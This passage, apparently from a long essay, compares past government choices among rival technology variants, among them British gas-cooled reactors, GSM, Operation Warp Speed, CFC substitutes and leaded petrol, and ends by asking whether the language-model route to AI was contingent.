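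The judges were not independent either. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), a study of the government's archives, reports that the Atomic Energy Authority assessed the bids with the CEGB, although one of the competing designs was the Authority's own. *The advanced gas-cooled reactor. A case study in reactor choice* (Rush, Mackerron and Surrey) also criticises the Authority's double role as developer and government adviser. According to *Why British nuclear flopped*, in Works in Progress, the winning company, Atomic Power Constructions, had submitted a token bid to show that it was still in business, and the Authority secretly helped with the technical documents. The Authority denied giving the company special treatment.

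Alec Cairncross, who headed the Government Economic Service, suspected that the assessment was biased. The Ministry of Power's scientific advisers could not check it because the CEGB withheld the figures, and the ministry's electricity division worried that the pressure vessel's design was unfinished. The Treasury didn't know about this worry and felt unqualified to challenge the engineers. In 1966 the Chancellor, James Callaghan, overruled his own officials because he feared that reopening the decision would damage exports, but Britain never exported an AGR.

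Construction of Dungeness B began before the design was complete. The steel lining of the pressure vessel was distorted, so the boilers did not fit, and the builders had to dismantle and rebuild half the lining. Atomic Power Constructions had collapsed by 1970.

The original choice is easier to defend than the orders that followed. Light-water reactors were also unproven at this size, and their American makers were selling them at a loss. But *britain counts the cost of wasted energy* (2002) recounts that Britain ordered four more AGR stations, to two modified designs, between 1967 and 1969. The government did not wait for results from the first station. No full-sized AGR had yet run, and none was running even in 1974.

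Britain could have waited before ordering more reactors. Christopher Hinton, chairman of the Central Electricity Generating Board, told a parliamentary committee that reported in 1963 that, with hindsight, he would have run the earlier gas-graphite programme more slowly. He would have built a new reactor every two or three years, perhaps with a small model of a new type in between. This was difficult because Britain's three groups of reactor builders needed about one order a year between them. Waiting might have put some of them out of business, but it would not have caused a shortage of electricity, because demand grew much more slowly than planners expected. The extra orders are therefore a plausible case of an avoidable, third-degree loss.

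The size of the loss is uncertain. In 1977 the economist David Henderson estimated that Britain had lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices on the AGR and the supersonic airliner Concorde together. His upper estimate for the AGR alone was £2.1 billion, compared with building light-water reactors instead. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* argues that he underestimated the cost of the alternative. On his figures, the light-water station that Britain later built at Sizewell should have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices, but it cost £2 billion. A series of stations might have been cheaper than this one-off, but Henderson probably still overstated the loss.

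Works in Progress also argues that the AGR was not bound to fail. The early stations suffered because different companies built different versions and had to solve the same problems separately. The last two stations, ordered in 1978, shared a design and took eight years, and one of them came within 5 percent of its estimated cost.

Stopping the programme required advice from a new source. In 1977 the Central Policy Review Staff, which advised the Cabinet across departments, recommended building two more AGRs to keep the builders in business and then publicly committing to American designs. The government accepted only the first part, but the next government adopted American designs. Henderson had thought that officials learned nothing from the AGR. Kelsey disagrees and credits the Review Staff with helping them face the failure.

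### Japan's bets on analogue television and logic programming

Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, started research on high-definition television in the 1960s and had a working system by the 1980s. Its picture had 1,125 lines, compared with 525 on ordinary Japanese sets. To fit this picture into a satellite channel, NHK compressed it with an analogue method called MUSE. Japan proposed its system as a world standard in 1986, but European governments refused to accept it.

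In 1990 the American company General Instrument announced that it could compress high-definition television digitally to fit an ordinary broadcast channel. Japan nevertheless began regular analogue high-definition broadcasts in 1991. In 1994 a senior official said Japan should move to digital, but manufacturers protested and he withdrew the remark within a day. The analogue service lasted until 2007, seven years after digital high-definition broadcasts had started. NHK had chosen well among the methods available in the early 1980s, so its original choice was at most a second-degree loss. The avoidable mistake was launching the service after a better method had appeared.

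Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry made a more speculative bet with the Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and spent roughly $400 million on computers designed for artificial intelligence. The researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. They built specialised machines that applied many rules at the same time.

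The Fifth Generation project's machines worked, but few people wanted them. Ordinary computers were improving so quickly that they could run similar programs without special hardware, and writing down the rules for a complicated task took a lot of work. The ministry offered the software free in 1992 and included neural networks in its next large computing project. The Fifth Generation project relied on both a way of programming and a kind of machine, so a problem with either could make it fail. But it had a fixed term and no industry came to depend on it, so it was much easier to end than the AGR.

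### Solyndra and the subsidies for solar power

Solyndra, a Californian company, made solar panels from glass tubes coated with a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium. Most panels use flat wafers of crystalline silicon, which was unusually expensive when the company was raising money. In 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan for a factory. The price of silicon was already collapsing, and Chinese manufacturers were expanding quickly. In early 2011 the department agreed that private investors who put in more money would be repaid before the taxpayer. Solyndra went bankrupt that September, having borrowed about $528 million.

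The bet depended on a price the department could not control, and the rescue in 2011 allowed Solyndra to keep spending after the evidence had turned against it. But the loan was part of a portfolio. The department also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it in 2013. By late 2014 the interest on the department's loans had slightly exceeded its losses, although the government also had its own borrowing costs. One failed loan doesn't show that the programme was a mistake, because a lender that never lost money would be avoiding the risky trials that private investors won't fund.

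Other governments paid for solar electricity without choosing a type of panel. From 2000, Germany guaranteed panel owners a fixed price per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. Demand from Germany and other countries, together with Chinese investment in factories, helped cut the price of panels by about 90 percent during the 2010s.

Government payments for solar electricity treated all types of panel alike but still favoured crystalline silicon. Buyers chose whatever was cheapest that year, usually crystalline silicon, and its makers gained experience that made it cheaper still. Thin-film panels fell from nearly a fifth of the market around 2009 to a few percent now. A policy that treats all variants alike can therefore strengthen the leader when returns increase with adoption. It is unclear whether this caused a loss, because silicon panels have become both cheap and efficient, and nobody knows how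 far thin film would have improved with the same sales. A government worried about strengthening the leader could fund trials of new materials separately from its support for solar electricity.

### Mobile phones and digital television

Europe's first mobile networks were mostly incompatible, so a phone often stopped working at the border. In 1982 European telephone authorities began work on a common digital standard, later called GSM. They tested competing prototypes in Paris in 1986 and made the main technical choices the following year, before anyone had sold a digital network. The European Community then told its members to reserve radio frequencies for the new system. Commercial service began in 1991, and by the mid-2000s GSM had most of the world's mobile users.

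The United States let each operator choose its own digital technology, while Europe settled early on a common standard, GSM. American phones worked on fewer networks, and mobile use spread more slowly than in much of Europe, though American customers also usually paid to receive calls, which discouraged use. But the American policy left room for code division, in which many phones share the same frequencies and the network separates their signals by code. Qualcomm developed this method after Europe had settled on GSM, and it became the basis of most third-generation networks, including Europe's.

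The United States held a contest to choose a single new television standard. In 1987 the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, set up an advisory committee, which received more than 20 proposals. The commission required the new signal to fit into an ordinary channel. A laboratory tested the surviving systems in 1991 and 1992, including an analogue one from NHK. In 1993 the committee rejected the analogue system but found no clear winner among the four digital ones, so it encouraged their developers to merge them. The commission adopted a standard based on the combined system in 1996.

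If the committee had chosen in 1988, it would probably have picked an analogue system. The delay gave digital compression time to appear, which supports David's suggestion that governments can help by postponing an irreversible commitment. The result still had faults. Around 1999 some broadcasters complained that indoor aerials received the signal badly and argued for the European method. The regulator, which had tested the systems before many people were watching them indoors, kept its choice.

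### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the US government spent more than $10 billion on Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines. It supported six leading candidates of three types. Two used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein. Two delivered similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and two contained the protein itself. The government paid manufacturers to build up production before trials had shown which vaccines worked.

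If each of the six candidates had an independent 40 percent chance of success, the chance of all six failing would be about 5 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single candidate. The real risk was higher because all six used the same viral protein and could have failed together. Both messenger-RNA vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020 and one of the virus-based vaccines followed in February 2021, but the protein vaccines took much longer.

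Large trials compared each vaccine with a placebo, and the drug regulator had announced in advance that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50 percent effective. Unlike reactor tests, these trials could produce a clear result within months. Several vaccines could also be in use at the same time, so the government never had to commit to one. Paying for six candidates made sense because every month of delay meant many more deaths.

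### What separates the better choices from the worse ones

| Case | Evidence at the time of commitment | Variants backed | Who judged | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AGR | One small pilot plant | One | Its developer and the state electricity company | None until the 1970s |
| Japanese analogue television | Working system, but digital rival announced before regular service | One | Mainly its developer and the ministry | Analogue service continued until 2007 |
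| Fifth Generation | Early research | One | The ministry and its researchers | Fixed term |
| Solyndra | First factory and falling silicon prices | Several companies in the wider portfolio | The lending department | Weak, since the department renegotiated the loan |
| GSM | Prototype tests | One, after a contest | Telephone authorities | Later generations of networks |
| US digital television | Laboratory tests | One, after a contest | Advisory committee and independent laboratory | Rejection after testing |
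| Solar payments | Panels already on sale | Any | Buyers | Governments could cut payments for new panels |
| Warp Speed | Early results, then large trials | Six vaccines of three types | Trials and the drug regulator | Failure in a trial |

The choices in television, mobile phones and vaccines went better partly because governments compared rivals before committing to one. The advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) also had rival bids, but the comparison was done on paper, with help from the AGR's developer. Independent tests of working systems seem to matter more than the number of bidders.

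The option to cancel a project is useful only if someone has both the information and the authority to use it. By 1970 officials responsible for Concorde were telling their minister that it was uneconomic and that cancelling it was a plausible option. Kelsey found that the minister left out much of this when he reported to the Cabinet. The project survived, although later governments limited production to a handful of aircraft. A rule that stops payments after a missed target, unless an outside body recommends continuing, would make it harder for a project's supporters to hide bad news.

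These features can't explain every result, because trials vary widely in cost. A laboratory can compare television signals in weeks, while a reactor may take ten years to build and several more to evaluate. Building six types of large reactor in parallel would have cost Britain far more than ordering one AGR and waiting, so a small country may do better to buy a variant that others have tested. Kelsey also notes that the Atomic Energy Authority had many of the qualities that admirers praise in NASA, including generous funding and freedom from political interference. He attributes their different results to competition, since Britain was challenging the United States when that country did most of the world's research.

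### How far the famous cases can be trusted

Famous cases are a biased sample, so they can't show how often governments choose the right variant. Henderson chose the AGR and Concorde because he thought they were exceptionally bad investments, and a bankrupt company like Solyndra attracts more attention than a borrower that repays its loan. Successes such as Warp Speed become famous because they went exceptionally well. Kelsey points out that the British state was much more effective in ordinary work, such as agriculture, roads and electricity supply.

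Economists have recently produced better evidence on industrial policy in general, which Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik review in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, first circulated in 2023. They argue that older studies often couldn't show whether policies worked, because governments may support industries that are already struggling or already growing. Newer studies, which look for comparable cases without support, find more favourable results. Lane, for example, found that the industries South Korea promoted in the 1970s grew faster than others and kept their advantage after the policy ended. But this evidence is about choosing an industry, such as shipbuilding or steel, rather than choosing among variants of a technology, such as types of reactor.

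The economist Sabrina Howell studied a case closer to choosing among unproven variants, comparing companies that narrowly won or narrowly missed research grants from the US Department of Energy. Winning a first grant, of about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. The larger grants that followed, of about $1 million, had no clear effect. Her results support paying for many small early trials, but she measured how the companies fared, so the results don't show whether the best energy technology eventually won.

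## Is choosing a technology's form more realistic than forgoing the technology?

Governments have often chosen badly among rival variants of a technology. But when a technology is dangerous, the main alternative to steering users toward a safer variant is to persuade them to forgo the technology, which removes its benefits along with its risks. Users who switch to a safer variant lose only the benefits that the riskier one had over it.

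Suppose the risky variant of a technology is worth 100 to each user and the safer one 90. A user who forgoes the technology loses 100, while one who switches to the safer variant loses 10. Steering users to the safer variant should also be easier to enforce than banning both. If inspectors catch one rule-breaker in five, a fine of just over 50 outweighs the gain from secretly using the risky variant, whereas a ban on both needs a fine of more than 500. A country that acts before its rivals also gives up less by steering than by banning, so it has less reason to wait for them.

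These figures leave out the harm to everyone else. Suppose each user of the risky variant does 150 of harm to other people and each user of the safer variant does 20. Society then loses 50 per user of the risky variant and gains 70 per user of the safer one, while forgoing the technology brings neither gain nor loss. But if each user of the safer variant did 95 of harm, society would lose 5 per user, and forgoing the technology would be better.

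### How a temporary push could become permanent

Increasing returns strengthen the case for steering, because the safer variant may improve until people prefer it even without a rule. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out when this would happen. In their model, an economy uses a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Scientists improve whichever input they expect to bring them more profit, which economists call directed technical change.

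Three things affect that profit. Scientists build on earlier work, so an improvement to the more advanced technology produces a better product. The more advanced technology also has the larger market if buyers can easily switch. But the less advanced input is scarcer and sells at a higher price. When the two inputs are good substitutes, the first two effects outweigh the price, and research goes to whichever technology is ahead. A dirty technology that starts ahead therefore keeps extending its lead.

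A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Once the clean technology is far enough ahead, scientists work on it without being paid extra, and the subsidy can end. A temporary subsidy can stop the growth of pollution only if clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage by which buyers shift their purchases towards one input when the other becomes 1 percent more expensive. If machines account for a third of production costs, the elasticity must be at least 1.5. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, cite estimates of between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy, and above 3 for electricity generation.

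Suppose the elasticity is 2.5, research is equally likely to succeed in either sector, and clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. In the model, clean research is then half as profitable as dirty research, so the government has to double the profit from clean research. If clean technology improves by 5 percent a year, it catches up in about 14 years. But if the government first waits ten years while dirty technology improves at the same rate, it has to more than triple the profit from clean research and subsidize it for about 24 years.

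When clean technology is a weaker substitute for dirty technology, the government has to intervene permanently, because progress in clean technology makes the whole economy richer and so raises demand for the dirty input too. The government also has to keep funding research on equipment that only cleans up after a dirty technology, because such equipment never replaces the technology itself. The model assumes a fixed number of scientists, so every extra clean project displaces a dirty one. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous acknowledge that this assumption matters.

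### Evidence from car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested these ideas on 3,412 firms and individual inventors in the car industry from 1986 to 2005. They counted only inventions patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States, which leaves out most minor ones. They classed electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and combustion engines as dirty. Fuel prices varied between countries mainly because of taxes, and firms faced different prices depending on where they expected to sell.

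A firm that faced 10 percent higher fuel prices took out about 10 percent more clean patents the next year and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. A firm with a 10 percent larger stock of existing dirty patents took out 5.6 percent more new dirty patents but only 1.4 percent more clean ones. Firms also followed other inventors' choice of clean or dirty technology in the countries where their own researchers worked.

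The team then simulated future patenting. With fuel prices at their 2005 level, the stock of clean patents would not overtake the stock of dirty patents until well after 2030. With a permanent price increase of 40 percent, it would do so in 2020. The same increase had much less effect in a simulation without path dependence, so path dependence, which had favoured combustion engines, would also have helped their replacements.

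These results are good evidence that prices affect the direction of research, but the size of the effect is less certain. When Aghion and colleagues started the analysis in 1991 instead, they still found about 8 percent more clean patents with their preferred method, but no significant effect with two others. They also found no effect from government research subsidies, which the theory recommends alongside a tax. Turning a patent into a car that people want to buy also takes much more work.

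### Refrigerants that spared the ozone layer

Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam for more than forty years when two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban. Production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

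*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) disputes the common explanation that industry already had substitutes for CFCs ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed. The paper tracks 14 candidate substitutes in patents and scientific articles, and compares them with molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group, or by about 135 percent under a second method. The rise was gradual, whereas patents would have jumped as soon as the treaty was signed if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

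Chemists had known the substitutes for CFCs on paper for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were poisonous and adapt them to many kinds of equipment. The Montreal Protocol gave them a reason to do so. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs, so companies could not expect to gain by moving production to those countries. The modest first target also prompted research that lowered the cost of further cuts.

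Every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole. The organization expects the ozone layer to recover by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 across most of the world.

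### Reactor fuel that is harder to turn into a bomb

Many research reactors used to run on highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235 and often more than 90 percent, a concentration high enough for a nuclear weapon. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert them to low-enriched fuel. To keep the same amount of uranium-235 in a core when enrichment falls from 93 to just under 20 percent, engineers need nearly five times as much uranium in the same space. They therefore had to develop denser fuels.

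The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) explains why the programme did not simply put more guards around the old fuel. Security can lapse or fail, so removing the material is a surer way to prevent theft. The US National Nuclear Security Administration counts the conversion of a Kyoto University facility as its 111th conversion or confirmed shutdown.

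That total combines conversions, which change the technology's form, with closures, which forgo it. An earlier count in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* separated the two: operators had converted 71 reactors and closed another 28 that had used highly enriched fuel, while 72 still used it. Many of the rest are hard to convert because they have unusual designs and run demanding experiments, and NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* says no approved low-enriched fuel is suitable for them. They include six powerful American reactors. Kazakhstan was still testing new fuel for its IGR reactor in early 2026, according to the National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

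The programme benefited from having few reactors to convert, most of them owned by governments or universities. The United States also supplied much of the fuel, and from 1992 American law allowed exports of highly enriched uranium only to operators who agreed to convert once a suitable fuel existed. Inspectors can measure enrichment directly, so an operator would struggle to pass off one fuel as the other.

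The 20 percent limit is a compromise, however. In 2024 the physicist Scott Kemp and colleagues argued in *Science* that several hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to just below this limit could make a workable bomb. Most research reactors hold far less than that, so conversion still makes a bomb much harder to build. But the argument matters for the larger reactors that companies now want to run on such fuel.

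### The long end of leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to prevent knocking, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment and can damage the engine. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned that exhaust fumes would harm the public. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban, and leaded petrol spread around the world.

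Lead began to disappear from American petrol in the 1970s, partly because it coats the catalyst in catalytic converters, then a new device for cleaning exhaust gases, and stops them working. In 1974 the government required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, and carmakers fitted filler openings too narrow for the nozzles of leaded pumps. Refiners could prevent engine knocking without lead, for example by changing the mix of hydrocarbons. In the 1980s regulators let refiners trade lead allowances, so those who could switch cheaply did so first.

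Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because petrol contained less lead. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel because it is harder to find a substitute that works in their engines.

This was much easier for drivers than giving up cars, because they hardly had to change their habits. But it took almost a century, even though people raised the alarm within two years. An available substitute evidently does little good until someone has the power and a reason to require it.

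### How steering can fail

A safer variant can cause a new kind of harm. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut their use through the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Meteorological Technology International's *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years* reports an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Gases already in equipment will remain a problem. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) puts the fluorinated gases that will enter products by 2050 at the equivalent of 61 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about a year and a half of the world's present emissions. Owners can keep much of this from escaping by preventing leaks and recovering the gas.

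Replacing CFCs was still worthwhile. CFCs are greenhouse gases too, and a kilogram of the most common HFC refrigerant traps only about an eighth as much heat over a century as the CFC it replaced. Governments could also use the existing treaty to move users off HFCs.

"Light" cigarettes are a worse case, because they were sold as safer but were not. Their filters had tiny holes that let in air and diluted the smoke, so machines measured less tar. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips and inhaled more deeply to get their usual dose of nicotine. In 2001 a review by the US National Cancer Institute found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Some people had switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting, so the supposedly safer form made them less likely to give up smoking. The United States banned labels such as "light" and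 "mild" from 2010.

In other cases the danger comes from what a technology is for. Changing its form can then reduce side effects, but it can't remove the harm that the user intends. In the 1950s American weapon designers worked on "clean" hydrogen bombs that produced much less radioactive fallout but could still destroy a city.

A safer variant can also give people most of what they need for the risky one. Light-water reactors run on uranium that is useless for a bomb, but the plant that enriches it can enrich it further, to weapons grade. Enriching uranium to 5 percent takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent. A research reactor, also a peaceful technology, shortened India's path to its 1974 nuclear test.

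Finally, inspectors may be able to detect a technology without being able to tell which variant it is. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with medium-range missiles, because a missile looks much the same whether it carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Their 1987 treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever their warheads, so inspectors only had to look for missiles.

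This problem can cancel the advantage in the opening example. Suppose inspectors catch 80 percent of people who use a banned technology, but only 5 percent of those who secretly use the risky variant when the safer one is legal. The ban needs a fine of just over 125, but the rule requiring the safer variant needs one of more than 200, even though complying with it means giving up only a tenth as much.

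### Acting before the harm is clear

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. In the model of directed technical change, which quantifies the second half of the dilemma, every year of delay widens the gap that the safer variant has to close.

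Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A related answer is to let a technology spread more slowly. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who raises the permitted scale of a technology as evidence about its safety comes in. Slow growth gives the regulator time to learn and gives people time to build institutions or find technical fixes before the harms become too large to manage.

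In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed another approach, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues recommended that funders and governments speed up three kinds of technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology less likely to cause harm, defensive technologies limit the damage, and substitutes do the same job with less risk.

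The three differ in how easy they are to sustain. By the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues, a good substitute can eventually spread without support, while an add-on that reduces harm needs support for as long as people use the risky technology. Where a substitute exists, steering towards it is therefore cheaper in the long run.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) defends shifting some research effort towards reducing risk, and compares this with climate policy that both promotes growth and subsidises renewable energy. Progress elsewhere would slow a little, but only because resources are limited.

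Critics doubt that anyone can put differential development into practice. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) supports it in principle but warns that slowing all the risky technologies together may require more coordination than countries can achieve. Funders would also have to judge a technology's dangers early, when Collingridge thought they would know least. Research can also have both protective and harmful uses. A study of how a virus might escape a vaccine, for example, may help people defend against such a virus or make one.

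The objection about coordination applies mainly to slowing technologies down, because a single country or charity can pay for better protective equipment or a safer substitute without anyone else's agreement. The other two objections are harder to answer, and they are reasons to prefer work whose benefits don't depend on a precise forecast, such as ventilation that would reduce the spread of almost any airborne disease.

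### Five conditions for successful steering

The cases suggest five conditions under which steering is likely to work:

1. **A close substitute** does nearly the same job at a similar cost, or could do so after more research.
2. **The hazard depends on the form** of the technology and not on its purpose.
3. **People know about the hazard before the risky variant becomes entrenched.**
4. **Inspectors can check the difference** between the variants in actual use.
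5. **The main actors can move together**, so that nobody gains much by staying behind.

| Case | Close substitute | Hazard depends on form | Early knowledge | Checkable difference | Joint movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Known molecules that needed development | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through trade rules |
| Research reactor fuel | For most reactors | Largely | Yes, but conversion began late | Yes | Yes, through fuel suppliers |
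| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes | Yes, but governments did not act | Yes | Within each country |
| "Light" cigarettes | No | No | No | The machine test was misleading | Yes, but towards a useless variant |

Early knowledge seems to be the least essential of these. Governments replaced CFCs after decades of use, while early warnings about lead had no effect for almost fifty years. Knowing sooner makes a technology easier to steer, but it can't make up for the lack of a substitute. Being able to check which variant people use matters most when they would gain by cheating. If the safer variant becomes cheaper than the risky one, people will keep using the safer one even if nobody checks.

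These four cases show that steering can work worldwide without people having to give up refrigeration, research reactors or cars, but like the famous cases of industrial policy, they can't show how often it works.

### When forgoing is the better aim

Forgoing a technology makes more sense than choosing its form when every form is dangerous, when the safer variant would still do more harm than good, or when anyone with the safer variant could quickly and secretly switch to the risky one. A complete ban can also be more practical if inspectors can recognise the technology but can't tell its variants apart, as the medium-range missile treaty shows.

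The sacrifice may also be smaller than it first appears. If a substitute provides 95% of a technology's benefit, giving the technology up loses only 5%. Whether such a change counts as steering or forgoing depends on how broadly the technology is described. Replacing the CFCs in refrigerators, for example, was forgoing if the technology is CFCs, but steering if it is refrigeration. Anyone who proposes to forgo a technology should therefore ask which needs it serves and whether something else can meet them.

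Forgoing a technology can also be temporary, which gives people time to develop a safer form. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, the following year, they agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Researchers had little to lose by waiting a few months, whereas a permanent ban would have closed the whole field to them.

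## Was the language-model route to advanced AI contingent?

People can choose a technology's form only if more than one form would work. The leading AI systems of 2026 mostly take the same form. Their developers follow the language-model route, training large neural networks to predict human text and then training them further on tasks. Four separate choices led to this route, and some could have gone differently more easily than others.

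A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. This method is called backpropagation. In pretraining on text, the right answer is the next token (a word or part of a word) in something a person wrote. To predict it well, a network has to learn grammar, facts and some of the reasoning behind the text. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The transformer is a design for neural networks that Google researchers published in 2017.

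Developers chose neural networks over hand-written rules, and text over games as the main starting point for training. They also chose the transformer over other designs, and reasoning in written words over reasoning in the network's internal numbers.

### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers wrote down facts and rules for a machine to apply. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that neural networks made little progress in those decades largely because they didn't suit the computers of the time. Hooker defines a "hardware lottery" as a case where a research idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation and networks with many layers, but few took neural networks seriously until the 2010s.

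Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a machine can do thousands of these multiplications at once. But ordinary processors handled instructions largely in sequence and were often delayed by waits for data from memory. The parallel computers of the 1980s were mostly built for logic programming. Chips for neural networks came later, but there was no consumer market to pay for them.

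Video games created a market for graphics processors (GPUs), which suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at the same time. Researchers began training neural networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, with a paper a year later that reported doing the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to think neural networks would have become dominant anyway. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation outperform methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Hooker's examples are consistent with this, since they show that unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks. She also admits that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different hardware.

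Japan's Fifth Generation project built hardware specifically for logic programming, and the approach still lost. Film studios and scientists also needed parallel chips, so demand didn't depend on games alone. Accidents therefore probably affected the date more than the outcome. Andrew Ng, an early user of GPUs, recalls in *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) that Huang turned Nvidia towards neural networks long before most people thought it wise. Under a more cautious manager, the change might have come years later.

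### Why text came before experience

Sutton's argument supports learning over hand-written rules, but it doesn't support learning from text over other kinds of learning. Between 2013 and 2019, many of the most celebrated results came from agents that learned to play games. The research company DeepMind built one that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Its AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) describes how a successor, AlphaZero, reached an even higher level by playing only against itself, without studying human games. By 2019 a further version, MuZero, could do this without being given the rules.

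OpenAI also trained game-playing agents, but in 2018 it released GPT, a transformer pretrained on text. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 1,500 times as many as the original GPT. Given a few examples, it could translate, answer questions or write simple code, although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks. AlphaZero, by contrast, needed training from scratch for each game.

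A game provides a perfect simulator and a clear score, so an earlier version of AlphaZero could train by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a business or treating a patient. Training on text needs no simulator, because the model predicts each token and the text supplies the correct answer. People had already put enormous amounts of text online for their own purposes.

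Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in 2025, thinks text is much too narrow a source for AI to learn from. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reports his calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or 115 terabytes in total. LeCun says the model's tokens are nearly all the text publicly available, but Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, which would be almost eight times the child's total. Byte counts are a poor measure in any case, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while people usually write down what they think is worth telling.

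The abundance of text made this route likely. Even one of its critics, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, calls human data "a kind of fossil fuel" that provided an amazing shortcut, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*. He thinks AI will eventually need systems that learn for themselves. Several groups had the idea of training on text at about the same time. Google and the Allen Institute for AI both released their own text-pretrained networks in 2018, so the idea did not depend on OpenAI. OpenAI's early willingness to spend heavily on larger models was less inevitable, and it probably produced results sooner.

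Developers still use learning from experience alongside learning from text. Since 2024 they have used reinforcement learning extensively to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose results a program can check. The competition between the two approaches therefore mainly determined which came first.

### Was the transformer much better than its rivals?

Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent, and the most successful type was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size internal summary of what it has read. Because each update depends on the one before, the network can't process a passage's thousandth token until it has processed the first 999.

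A transformer keeps a separate record for every token and looks up the relevant ones using a process called attention. In training, it can work on all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits GPUs. But it has to compare every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

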